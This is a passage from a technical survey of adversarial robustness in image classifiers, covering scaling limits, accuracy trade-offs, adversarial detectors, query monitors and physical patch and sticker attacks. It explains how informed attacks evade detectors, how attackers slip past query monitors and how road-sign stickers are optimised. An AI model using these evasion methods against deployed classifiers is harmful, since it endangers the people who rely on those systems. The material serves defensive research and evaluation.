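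The estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates the fitted curve by about nine orders of magnitude, and the experiments used one family of networks and one dataset. A new training method or network design could follow a different curve. The fits support the claim that scaling up the methods of 2024 gives little improvement for the added compute more strongly than the claim that 90% is a permanent ceiling.

The researchers also tried to explain why the curve would level off below 100%. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these altered images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The researchers assumed that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, which put average human accuracy at 90.46%, very close to the fitted limit.

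Some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

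A limit of 8/255 is therefore loose enough for an attack on a 32 by 32 pixel picture to change what a person sees. Such changes account for about 7 of the 26 points the network is missing, and the other 19 come from pictures that still counted as valid. The human figure is rough because all three people worked on the project and the attack targeted the network, not them.

### The cost in clean accuracy

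Researchers disagree about whether making a network robust has to reduce its clean accuracy. The alternating-intervals example from Zhang, Xing and colleagues proves that it can, but photographs may not resemble that example. Bunzel's comparison suggests that it does in practice. On CIFAR-10, no robust network equalled the clean accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design, and the directly matched ones were 4.8 to 7.8 points lower.

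Wang and colleagues argue that much of the loss comes from how adversarial training treats its examples. Their method weakens the attack on images near the boundary between classes. It also makes two variants of a picture, for instance by cropping or flipping it, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked variants and penalises the network if its output on the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked variants. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the full method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%.

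The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Bunzel compares robust networks with undefended ones, while Wang and colleagues compare their method with plain adversarial training. Their gain of about one point on both measures closes little of the gap with an undefended network. Their results also show a trade-off on a larger network, where a second version of the method gained 0.3 points of robust accuracy over the first but lost 4.7 points of clean accuracy.

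Extra training images have eased the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy more than any change to the training objective. Clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 30 between the network of Mądry and colleagues and the 2024 leader.

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method on the RobustBench list, combines a robust network with a more accurate one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The best single networks trained on 50 million generated images reach about 93.3% and 71%, so MixedNUTS gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy. It also has to run two networks on every image.

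The loss of accuracy on clean images also depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make. In Bunzel's comparison, only the CIFAR-10 test with a 2-norm limit of 0.5 included robust models that matched or beat the undefended reference on clean images. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, much less than the 8 that the infinity-norm test allows.

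### Too many images count as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric explanation for the remaining errors. They studied the set of all possible images that a network gives a particular label, such as "cat", with more than 90% probability. They sampled this set by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. For an ordinary network, the results still looked like noise to people.

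They then estimated how many dimensions each set has, meaning roughly how many independent ways its images can vary. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three equal variances of 1 give 9/3 = 3 dimensions. Variances of 4, 1 and 0 give 25/17, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

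A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a set of these images can have at most 3,072 dimensions. By one measure, the sets of images that the ordinary network confidently assigned to each class had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class had about 10. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment.

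A simplified model links adversarial examples to the number of dimensions in which a set of images can vary. The squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the squared distance between two random images of 3,072 values averages 512. Each dimension in which the set can vary reduces the squared distance from a random image to the set by about 1/6. In the model, the squared distance falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50 when it has nearly all of them. If the "cat" set had that many dimensions, a small change would be enough to move a picture of a dog into it.

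If this is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions. Even the most robust had about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio, compared with 10 for photographs. In the network from *Robust Principles*, the three classes with recognisable samples (horse, dog and deer) had between 80 and 140.

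This is a correlation, and adversarial training could lower the dimension as a side effect of making a network robust. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the pattern. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to the correct class on test images they classify correctly, so for them the threshold selects unusually convincing images. A stronger test would be to train a network directly for fewer dimensions and then measure its robustness.

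### From one norm to another

All the records above use the same norm for training and testing. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust networks under several norms, including the 1 norm. This norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it is 7 for the change (3, −4, 0). The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for six of these networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The limits are 12 for the 1 norm and 0.5 for the 2 norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

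| Norm used in training | 1 norm | 2 norm | Infinity norm (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity, most robust network | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| Infinity, small network | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| 2, same small design | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| 1, 2 and infinity together | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

Training against the infinity norm carries over well to the 2 norm at this limit but badly to the 1 norm. A 1-norm attacker can concentrate the change on a few values and move 12 of them from one end of the scale to the other, while infinity-norm training never moves any value by more than 8/255. The total size of the change does not explain the failure, since moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a 1 norm of about 96, eight times the limit in the test.

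Training against several norms at once should give the most even protection. The three-norm network's lowest score is 35.5%, far above the 9.1% of the most robust infinity-norm network, but it scores 31 points lower under the infinity norm. The small network trained only on the 2 norm scores higher than the three-norm network in every column. These networks differ in more than their attack sets, so the table doesn't show how much the extra norms alone reduce accuracy. Running a separate seven-step PGD attack for each of three norms takes 22 gradients per batch, compared with 8 for one norm.

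On ImageNet, a network's design also affects how well robustness to one norm carries over to others. An older network trained against the infinity norm, which Scionis and colleagues tested, scored 39.1% under that norm but only 3.0% under the 1 norm and 2.2% under the 2 norm. A network from Singh, Croce and Hein scored 53.8%, 36.1% and 31.6% under the same three norms. Singh and colleagues also trained only against the infinity norm, but they replaced the network's first stage, which normally cuts the picture into patches, with a stack of convolutions (small filters that slide across the picture). They found that this change improved robustness to the 1 and 2 norms.

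A ranking of networks by robustness at one attack limit may not hold at another, even under the norm used in training. When Scionis and colleagues varied the infinity-norm limit on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places in the ranking. They therefore also scored each network over a range of limits, as a percentage of the robustness obtained by picking the most robust network for each image. On CIFAR-10, the most robust infinity-norm network scored 87.7% under the infinity norm and 36.0% under the 0 norm, which allows large changes to a few pixels. The best network under the 0 norm, which was trained against 0-norm attacks, scored 72.2% under that norm and 13.5% under the infinity norm.

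## How adversarial detectors work and how they fare against informed attackers

A detector only has to detect that someone has altered an image, not find the image's correct label. This looks easier than robust classification, and the original classifier keeps its accuracy on the clean images that the detector accepts. Many detectors catch nearly all the adversarial examples made by attackers who don't know about the detector, but attackers who know about it have usually found examples that fool both the classifier and the detector.

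Every detector relies on the assumption that adversarial inputs differ measurably from ordinary ones in some way other than being misclassified. The detector computes a score for this difference and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold.

### Detection rates, false alarms and the area under the curve

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Defenders often fix the false-alarm rate first, for example by choosing a threshold that 5% of clean images exceed. Even a low rate can be a burden. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the detector judges each frame separately, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 18 false alarms a minute.

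The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random ordinary one. Suppose three ordinary images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two adversarial images score 0.5 and 0.9. The adversarial image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores would give an AUC of 50% on average. An AUC below 50% means that adversarial images tend to score lower than ordinary ones.

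A detector can have a moderate AUC and still be useless, because much of the area under the curve comes from false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports one test in which the detector had an AUC of 64.5% but caught only 2.7% of the adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Random alarms at that rate would have caught about 5%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recommends that evaluations report, at a minimum, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

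### What detectors measure

The most direct approach is to train a second neural network to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones, and to use its estimated probability that an image is adversarial as the score. Metzen and colleagues (2017) connected such a network to the classifier's inner layers instead of to the pixels. Grosse and colleagues (2017) used adversarial re-training on the classifier itself, but labeled the adversarial examples as an extra class instead of with their correct classes. Both designs rely on later attacks resembling those in the training data.

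Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues published in 2018, compares the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image, for instance by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels. The detector adds up the changes in the class probabilities and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, if the probabilities of two classes change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7, the total is 1.2. The method assumes that simplifying an image destroys an attacker's faint pattern but leaves the content of an ordinary picture intact. A related detector changes the network instead of the image. It runs the same image about 30 times with dropout, which switches off random units, and measures how much the outputs vary.

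MagNet, from 2017, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on ordinary images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly. MagNet scores each image by how much it differs from its reconstruction, and the defender sets the detection threshold from the scores of clean images.

Other detectors work with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network's inner layers convert an image. They compare a new embedding z with those of clean images, on the assumption that an attack pushes z out of the region that clean images occupy. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, use four scores of this kind:

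- The neighbour distance is the average distance from z to its k nearest clean embeddings. The detector raises an alarm when it is large.
- The Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), measures how far z lies from the clean average μ relative to the spread Σ of the clean data. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 1, a shift of 3 in the first feature gives a distance of 1, and the same shift in the second gives a distance of 3.
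- A kernel density estimate adds up a contribution from every clean embedding, which shrinks with its distance from z. Here a low total sets off the alarm.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. From the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest clean embeddings, it computes 1 / (−(1/k) Σ log(r_j / r_max)). Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give about 1.4, while 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. A high value suggests that z lies off the thin region where clean embeddings gather. A simple classifier combines the values from several layers and makes the decision.

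Statistical detectors test a whole batch of inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares recent queries with a reference set of clean images, using a statistic such as the difference in how widely their embeddings spread. To set the threshold, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the splits exceed, which limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches. The test assumes that a large enough share of the batch is adversarial. An alarm doesn't identify which images are adversarial, and a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger one.

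The last family of detectors looks for the queries an attacker sends while searching for an adversarial example. A black-box attacker who sees only the model's labels may need tens of thousands of very similar queries to find one. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes several systems that watch for such series. Blacklight stores short fingerprints of pieces of each query and raises an alarm when a new query shares too many fingerprints with an old one. An earlier system compared only queries from the same user account, so an attacker with several accounts could evade it. These systems assume that ordinary users rarely send long series of nearly identical images, which is not true of security cameras.

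### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows it completely, and one who knows its design but not its parameters. The informed attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ ℓ_class(x′) + ℓ_det(x′) ]

The first term keeps the change small. The term ℓ_class stays high until the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, and ℓ_det stays high until the detector's score looks ordinary. The constant c weights these two terms against the size of the change. The attacker can therefore use gradients to optimise the detector's score as well as the classifier's output.

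The table shows four of the results. Its last two columns give the average L2 norm of the change needed to fool the classifier alone and to fool both the classifier and the detector. The digits come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals.

| Detector | Images | Detection rate, uninformed attack | Change, classifier alone | Change, classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
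| Separate network on the image | Digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Variation under dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The informed attack succeeded every time against the two detectors in the first rows and 98% of the time against the dropout detector. To evade the detectors that used a second network or an extra class, the attacker had to make the change to the image only 10% to 34% larger. The version by Metzen and colleagues had caught 99% of the examples from older, weaker attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade it, the detector caught 81% of the examples and falsely flagged 28% of clean images.

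An attacker without the model's parameters did almost as well. Carlini and Wagner trained two models with an extra class, each on a different half of the digits, then generated adversarial examples against the first and tested them on the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, and the average change to the images was only 4% larger than in the same experiment without the defence.

The tests also showed that some of the measured differences were not general properties of adversarial examples. One detector looked for unusual amounts of certain statistical components in adversarial digits. These components mostly described the border pixels, which are almost always black in the digit collection and which typical attacks had changed slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 pictures, which have no such border. Kernel density worked on digits, where the informed attacker had to raise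 the average change from 2.05 to 3.81 to evade it. But on CIFAR-10, the nearest adversarial example had a higher density score than the original picture 80% of the time.

Blurring the image before classification removed 80% of the adversarial examples that barely fooled the network when the attacker didn't expect the blur. But a fixed blur amounts to one more layer at the start of the network, and when the attacker computed gradients through it, fooling the network required no larger a change to the image than it did without the blur. The test used at the time to check images in batches could not tell 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from clean ones.

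Dropout was the only defence that Carlini and Wagner did not regard as completely broken. On CIFAR-10, it made the change needed for a successful attack about five times larger, though people still could not see it. Their first informed attack on dropout failed because the detector's score varied on a very different scale from the classifier's, and no single value of the weighting constant c balanced the two. The detector caught 60% of that attack's examples, and would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there. They then rewrote the objective to seek the same wrong answer from many random versions of the network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

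Most designers of the ten detectors had not tried an informed attack, but later teams often did. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry tested thirteen newer defences, several of them detectors. They circumvented all thirteen by tailoring attacks to each, even though the designers had already tried informed attacks of their own.

### How a robust detector yields a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why such failures are unsurprising. He proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size e can build a classifier robust to changes of size e/2. The classifier is usually far too slow to use, but it needs no additional training data.

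Tramèr treats the detector and the original classifier as one system, which gives every input either a label or a rejection. The system is robust around a clean image x at distance e if it labels x correctly and, for every image within e of x, gives the correct label or a rejection. He builds a classifier without a reject option in two steps:

1. Run the system on the incoming image z. If it gives a label, use that label.
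2. If it rejects z, search all images within e/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most e/2 to produce z. If the system accepts z in step 1, its label is correct, because the system can accept an image within e of x only with the correct label. Otherwise, the search in step 2 must find an image, because the system accepts x and x lies within e/2 of z. Any image w that the search finds is also within e/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within e of x. The system therefore accepts w with the correct label, and the classifier labels z correctly.

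An input with a single value shows why the distance halves. Let x be 5 and e be 2. The system answers "A" between 4.5 and 5.5, rejects everything else between 3 and 7, and wrongly answers "B" above 7. An attacker who can move x by up to 1 sends 6. The system rejects 6, and a search from 5 to 7 finds only "A". If the attacker could send 6.5, the search would run from 5.5 to 7.5 and might find "B".

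The proof also works in the other direction. Given a classifier robust at e/2, a detector can reject every image that the classifier labels differently from another image within e/2. If the detector accepted an attacked image with the wrong label, the point halfway between that image and the clean one would have the wrong label too. But that point lies within e/2 of the clean image, where the classifier is correct by assumption. This detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy, since it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

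The theorem lets researchers compare a claim about a detector with the much better tested record of robust classifiers, though it does not rule out detection. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. He estimated a minimum robust accuracy for each system by subtracting its false-alarm rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. One detector missed 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on 20% of clean images, and its classifier had an error rate of 5%, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 56% for changes of up to 4 in the ℓ2 norm. The best classifier reached 10% robust accuracy at half that distance.

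For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The claim for feature squeezing implied at least 67% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, where the best comparable classifier had 54%. The claim for a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance was 81% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% at 10/255. That would still be a breakthrough today, since the 2024 record by Bartoldson and colleagues is 73.71% at the smaller limit of 8/255. Another team claimed at least 74% on digits for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large can often turn one digit into another, so no detector could reach that accuracy.

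Tramèr acknowledges that a very slow classifier might be easier to build than a fast one, in which case some of the claims could be true. He considers this unlikely because adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that data limits them more than computing power does. Defences with mathematical guarantees support his view, and weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. The best guaranteed classifier on CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255, almost exactly what the theorem predicts.

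A claim that looks modest by this standard can still be wrong. Roth and colleagues claimed 66% for their detector at 8/255, below the 79% of the best classifier at 4/255, but it was one of the thirteen defences that the 2020 attacks broke. The theorem also covers only attack sets defined by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which does not obey it, so patch detectors need separate evidence.

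### The detectors of 2026

Several of the newest detectors protect vision-language models, which learn from captioned images. The best known of these models, CLIP, converts images and texts into embeddings in a shared space, where an image lies close to its description. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues observed that these embeddings vary mostly along a few directions. They argue that an attack moves an image's embedding along directions in which clean images vary little, which increases its distance from the embeddings of clean images.

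*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that compares each image with a fixed collection of general text prompts. It condenses the similarities into 43 numbers that describe, for example, how evenly the image matches seven groups of prompts and how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. The full version processes four variants of each image and takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the neighbour distance.

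The table compares results for fixed attacks, which ignore the detector, and informed attacks. The figures for *GeoDetect* come from one version of CLIP on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The other figures come from CIFAR-10. The USAD rows give the share of batches of ten adversarial images that set off the alarm.

| Detector | Measure | Fixed attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
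| *GeoDetect*, neighbour distance | AUC | 100% | 61.2% |
| *GeoDetect*, local dimensionality | AUC | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| Response profiles, PGD | AUC | 98.9% | 82.4% |
| Response profiles, Carlini–Wagner attack | AUC | 99.6% | 78.6% |
| USAD, spread of embeddings only | Detection rate | 100% | 18.6% |
| USAD, both statistics | Detection rate | 100% | 81.8% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' figures hardly support their claim that their detector is robust to informed attacks. On Flickr30k, the AUC of the neighbour distance fell to between 50% (random guessing) and 68% across the four models they tested. Local dimensionality did better on some models, with an AUC of up to 92% on Flickr30k and 95% on a second dataset.

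The informed attacks behind these results were probably weak. In 8 of the 40 comparisons, the detector scored higher against the informed attack than against the fixed one. On one model, the local dimensionality detector rose from 74% to 90%. An informed attacker can always use the fixed attack, so a well-designed informed attack should never do worse. Some of the tests also used smaller reference batches, which may explain part of the difference. The attack gave the detector's score a fixed weight of 0.1, and other weights might have worked better. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also used a stronger informed attack, which alternates between fooling the model and evading the detector, and again call the detector robust.

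The 77% to 86% that response profiles kept under informed attacks is doubtful for a similar reason. In the same experiments, a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 74.1% under informed PGD. In *Learning to Verify*, by the same two researchers, an informed attack reduced a simplified Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 to 0.6%, and all the attack's adversarial examples passed the detector. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first detector protected CLIP and the second protected a small image classifier. But a gap this large suggests that a better attack on the CLIP detectors exists.

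Zhou and colleagues combined two statistics in USAD, the spread of the embeddings and their sensitivity to random noise. Their informed attack easily hid the change in spread but had more trouble hiding both at once. With batches of 20 images instead of 10, USAD detected 99.8% of the informed attacks, but these batches contained only adversarial images. In a test with fixed attacks and batches of 50, the detection rate was 90% when 20 of the images were adversarial and 35% when 10 were. An attacker who sends a few adversarial images among many ordinary ones can therefore often escape detection without changing the attack.

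A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers no longer fits when the owner replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this by keeping most of the old detector and training an adapter for the new network. In the final tests, which all used informed attacks, the average AUC was 87.7%. With a fixed threshold, the detector correctly classified 70.8% of the images as clean or adversarial.

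The separate results suggest that these attacks, too, were far from optimal. The AUC was 83.6% under the one-step attack, so it averaged about 89% under the three attacks with 20 to 100 steps. More steps within the same limit should make evasion easier. A likely cause is the equal weight that every experiment gave to the classifier's loss and the detector's loss. The classifier's loss can keep growing long after the image is misclassified, so the attack may spend its later steps on a classifier it has already fooled. The researchers point out that the attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 9%, but this does not show how strongly the attacks were optimized to evade the detector.

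### Adversarial training for the detector

*Learning to Verify* has the most convincing tests of informed attacks among the 2026 image detectors. The system keeps an ordinary classifier and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. At each training step, an attack searches for images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier, and the verifier learns to give them their original labels. In use, the score is one minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. The threshold for each class lets 95% of clean images through.

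Three attacks with an infinity-norm limit of 8/255 produced almost the same results, although the verifier had trained against only one of them. Between 51% and 57% of the successful adversarial examples passed the verifier, depending on the dataset. Older detectors did much worse against attacks aimed directly at each one, with 97% to 100% of the examples passing those based on confidence, energy (another summary of the classifier's outputs), Mahalanobis distance or inner-layer activity. Without adversarial training, the verifier also let 99.8% of the examples pass.

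The protection also depended on the norm used in training, as it does for adversarially trained classifiers. Under a 2-norm attack with a limit of 3.0, about 95% of the examples passed the detector on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of house numbers, and 38% passed on STL-10, a collection of photographs. On CIFAR-10, this limit allowed larger overall changes than a limit of 8/255 per value, since changing every value in a picture by 8/255 gives a 2 norm of only about 1.7.

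Tramèr's formula lets us compare the whole system with an ordinary robust classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error rate was 6.6%, the false-alarm rate 5.6% and the missed-attack rate 57.2%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 31%, or about 40% if the three kinds of error overlap as much as possible. The plain adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' experiments had a robust accuracy of 46.7% at the same limit without rejecting any images. The comparison favours the verifier, because its attackers had to produce a specific wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

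The system with the verifier accepts and correctly labels at least 88% of clean images, compared with 83% for the network of Wang and colleagues. For an operator who expects few attacks, that may matter more than its lower robustness.

### Monitoring queries

To evade a query monitor, an attacker has to disguise a series of images rather than a single one. Lee and colleagues exploited the fact that Blacklight's fingerprints are only a fast approximation of similarity. They made queries that were close to each other but had different fingerprints, and used them to complete an attack without being detected.

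Lee and colleagues' own monitor compares pieces of each image, chosen so that the attacker cannot predict them. It then checks whether the model's output probabilities are related over time. An attacker leaves a pattern by basing each query on earlier answers, and Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in the frames of an ordinary surveillance video. This check lets the monitor use a looser definition of similarity without stopping many harmless series of queries.

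Against four common black-box attacks, the monitor's detection rate reached 100% with at most 6% false alarms. The best earlier monitor in the comparison had a 97% detection rate with 42% false alarms. The new monitor also withstood OARS, an adaptive attack that adds random variation to its queries until they no longer count as similar. But OARS targets the similarity check, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would fare against an attacker who also tries to hide the pattern of queries over time.

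A query monitor does not protect against a white-box attacker, who can compute gradients without sending any queries. It also helps little against an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a substitute model and relies on transferability, because the protected system may receive only the finished example.

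## How physical constraints change what an attacker can do

Attackers who use stickers or forge meter readings can make larger changes than a norm limit allows, but only of certain kinds. They usually have to choose these changes without knowing some details of the final input, such as the camera angle or the readings of meters they have not broken into.

### Three attack sets

Let x be the original input and δ the attacker's change to it. Under an infinity-norm limit of ε, the attacker may use any change in the set

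S_norm = { δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

A sticker that covers the pixels in a region R gives the set

S_patch = { δ : δᵢ = 0 for every i outside R }

Inside R, the new pixel values only have to lie between 0 and 1. For meters, let C be the set of sensors that the attacker controls. If the physical laws are linear equations, the set is

S_meter = { δ : δᵢ = 0 for every i outside C, and Φδ = 0 }

Each row of the matrix Φ holds the coefficients of one law. For three ammeters with m₁ = m₂ + m₃, the row is (1, −1, −1). The true readings satisfy the law, so the forged readings satisfy it whenever the attacker's changes do.

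Some physical laws are inequalities. Li and colleagues give the example of a water pipe whose main meter reading must exceed the sum of the readings from two meters downstream. The condition on the forged readings is Φ(x + δ) ≤ b, and the attacker can use any slack between the two sides. An equation with an allowance for measurement noise also takes this form.

A patch can far exceed the usual norm limit. For example, a 7 by 7 patch on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels might change every value it covers by 0.5. The patch covers 49 of the 1,024 pixels, or about 5%. The table compares this change with the largest one that an infinity-norm limit of 8/255 allows.

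| Measure of the change | 7 by 7 patch | Full use of the 8/255 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 2 norm | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 norm | 73.5 | 96.4 |
| Values changed | 147 | 3,072 |

The patch changes pixels by up to about 16 times the infinity-norm limit, but its changes add up to less than those the norm-bounded attacker can make. The norm-bounded attacker can also alter the 95% of the image outside the patch, so neither attacker's set of possible changes contains the other's.

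Raising the norm limit until it covers the patch does not work, because at a limit of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label them all correctly.

### Choosing a pattern before the photograph is taken

Wang and colleagues' survey of physical attacks represents the model's input as x + R(M(δ), c), where M is the process of manufacturing the pattern δ, R is the process by which the sensor records it, and c is the set of conditions such as distance, angle and light. The attacker chooses δ but does not control c.

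Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising the average result over many conditions, a method they called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and looks for the altered object x′ that solves

max_x′ E_t∼T [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

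Here y* is the label the attacker wants, t(x′) is the object as the camera might record it, and d measures how different it looks from the original. The weight λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the attack draws new random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the gradients.

Suppose one pattern produces the target label with probability 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, and another does so with probability 0.6 from the front and 0.5 from the side. The average logarithm is −2.31 for the first and −0.60 for the second. Leaving aside the visual difference, the method selects the second pattern, which works moderately well from both angles.

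For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering the object from a random viewpoint. Each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of points in the surface pattern, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a turtle on a colour 3D printer. Because the printer did not reproduce colours reliably, they included colour errors of up to 30% among the random transformations. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times, "turtle" twice and something else 16 times. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso got that label in 59 photographs.

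An attacker generally has to change the input more for an attack to work under a wider range of conditions. For simulated solid objects, the reported change per pixel was about a hundred times that for flat pictures, yet the attack produced the attacker's chosen label in only 83.4% of views, compared with 96.4% for flat pictures. The attack is also not guaranteed to work under conditions that the attacker did not include.

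Having to choose one pattern in advance is a real disadvantage, which an inequality makes precise:

max_δ E_t [ J(t(x + δ)) ] ≤ E_t [ max_δ J(t(x + δ)) ]

A fixed sticker can't cause a higher average loss than an attacker could cause by replacing the sticker before every photograph. A model that withstands every sticker in every view therefore also withstands a fixed one, but a model can be safe from fixed stickers without meeting that stricter standard.

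In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a patch by averaging over background pictures and positions as well as transformations, so it works in scenes the attacker has never seen. In one test, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective than a patch of the same size. Brown and colleagues concluded that defending only against small changes is insufficient.

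### Printable colours and oblique views

Eykholt and colleagues added two constraints for their road-sign stickers. A mask K, with ones where the stickers go and zeros elsewhere, keeps the change on the sign. A non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. The attack minimises

λ‖K·δ‖ + score + E_xᵢ [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(K·δ)), y*) ]

The images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, because simulated transformations may miss some physical effects. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in each image. The loss J is low when the classifier f outputs the attacker's target label y*.

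To compute the score, the attacker multiplies together each colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products. If a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and pure white would score zero.

To find a good place for the stickers, they first ran the attack with a mask over the whole sign and a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The pixels that still changed showed where the classifier was most vulnerable.

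Their best-known stickers succeeded partly because the researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it in the same way. With roughly random crops, the average rate at which the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to 70% on one classifier and from 80% to 60% on the other. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, so imprecise cropping gave little protection.

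Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured where a fixed patch works. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each on average. The attacker knew the classifier and wanted a particular wrong label. The patches succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs overall, with large differences between views:

| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
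|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | – |

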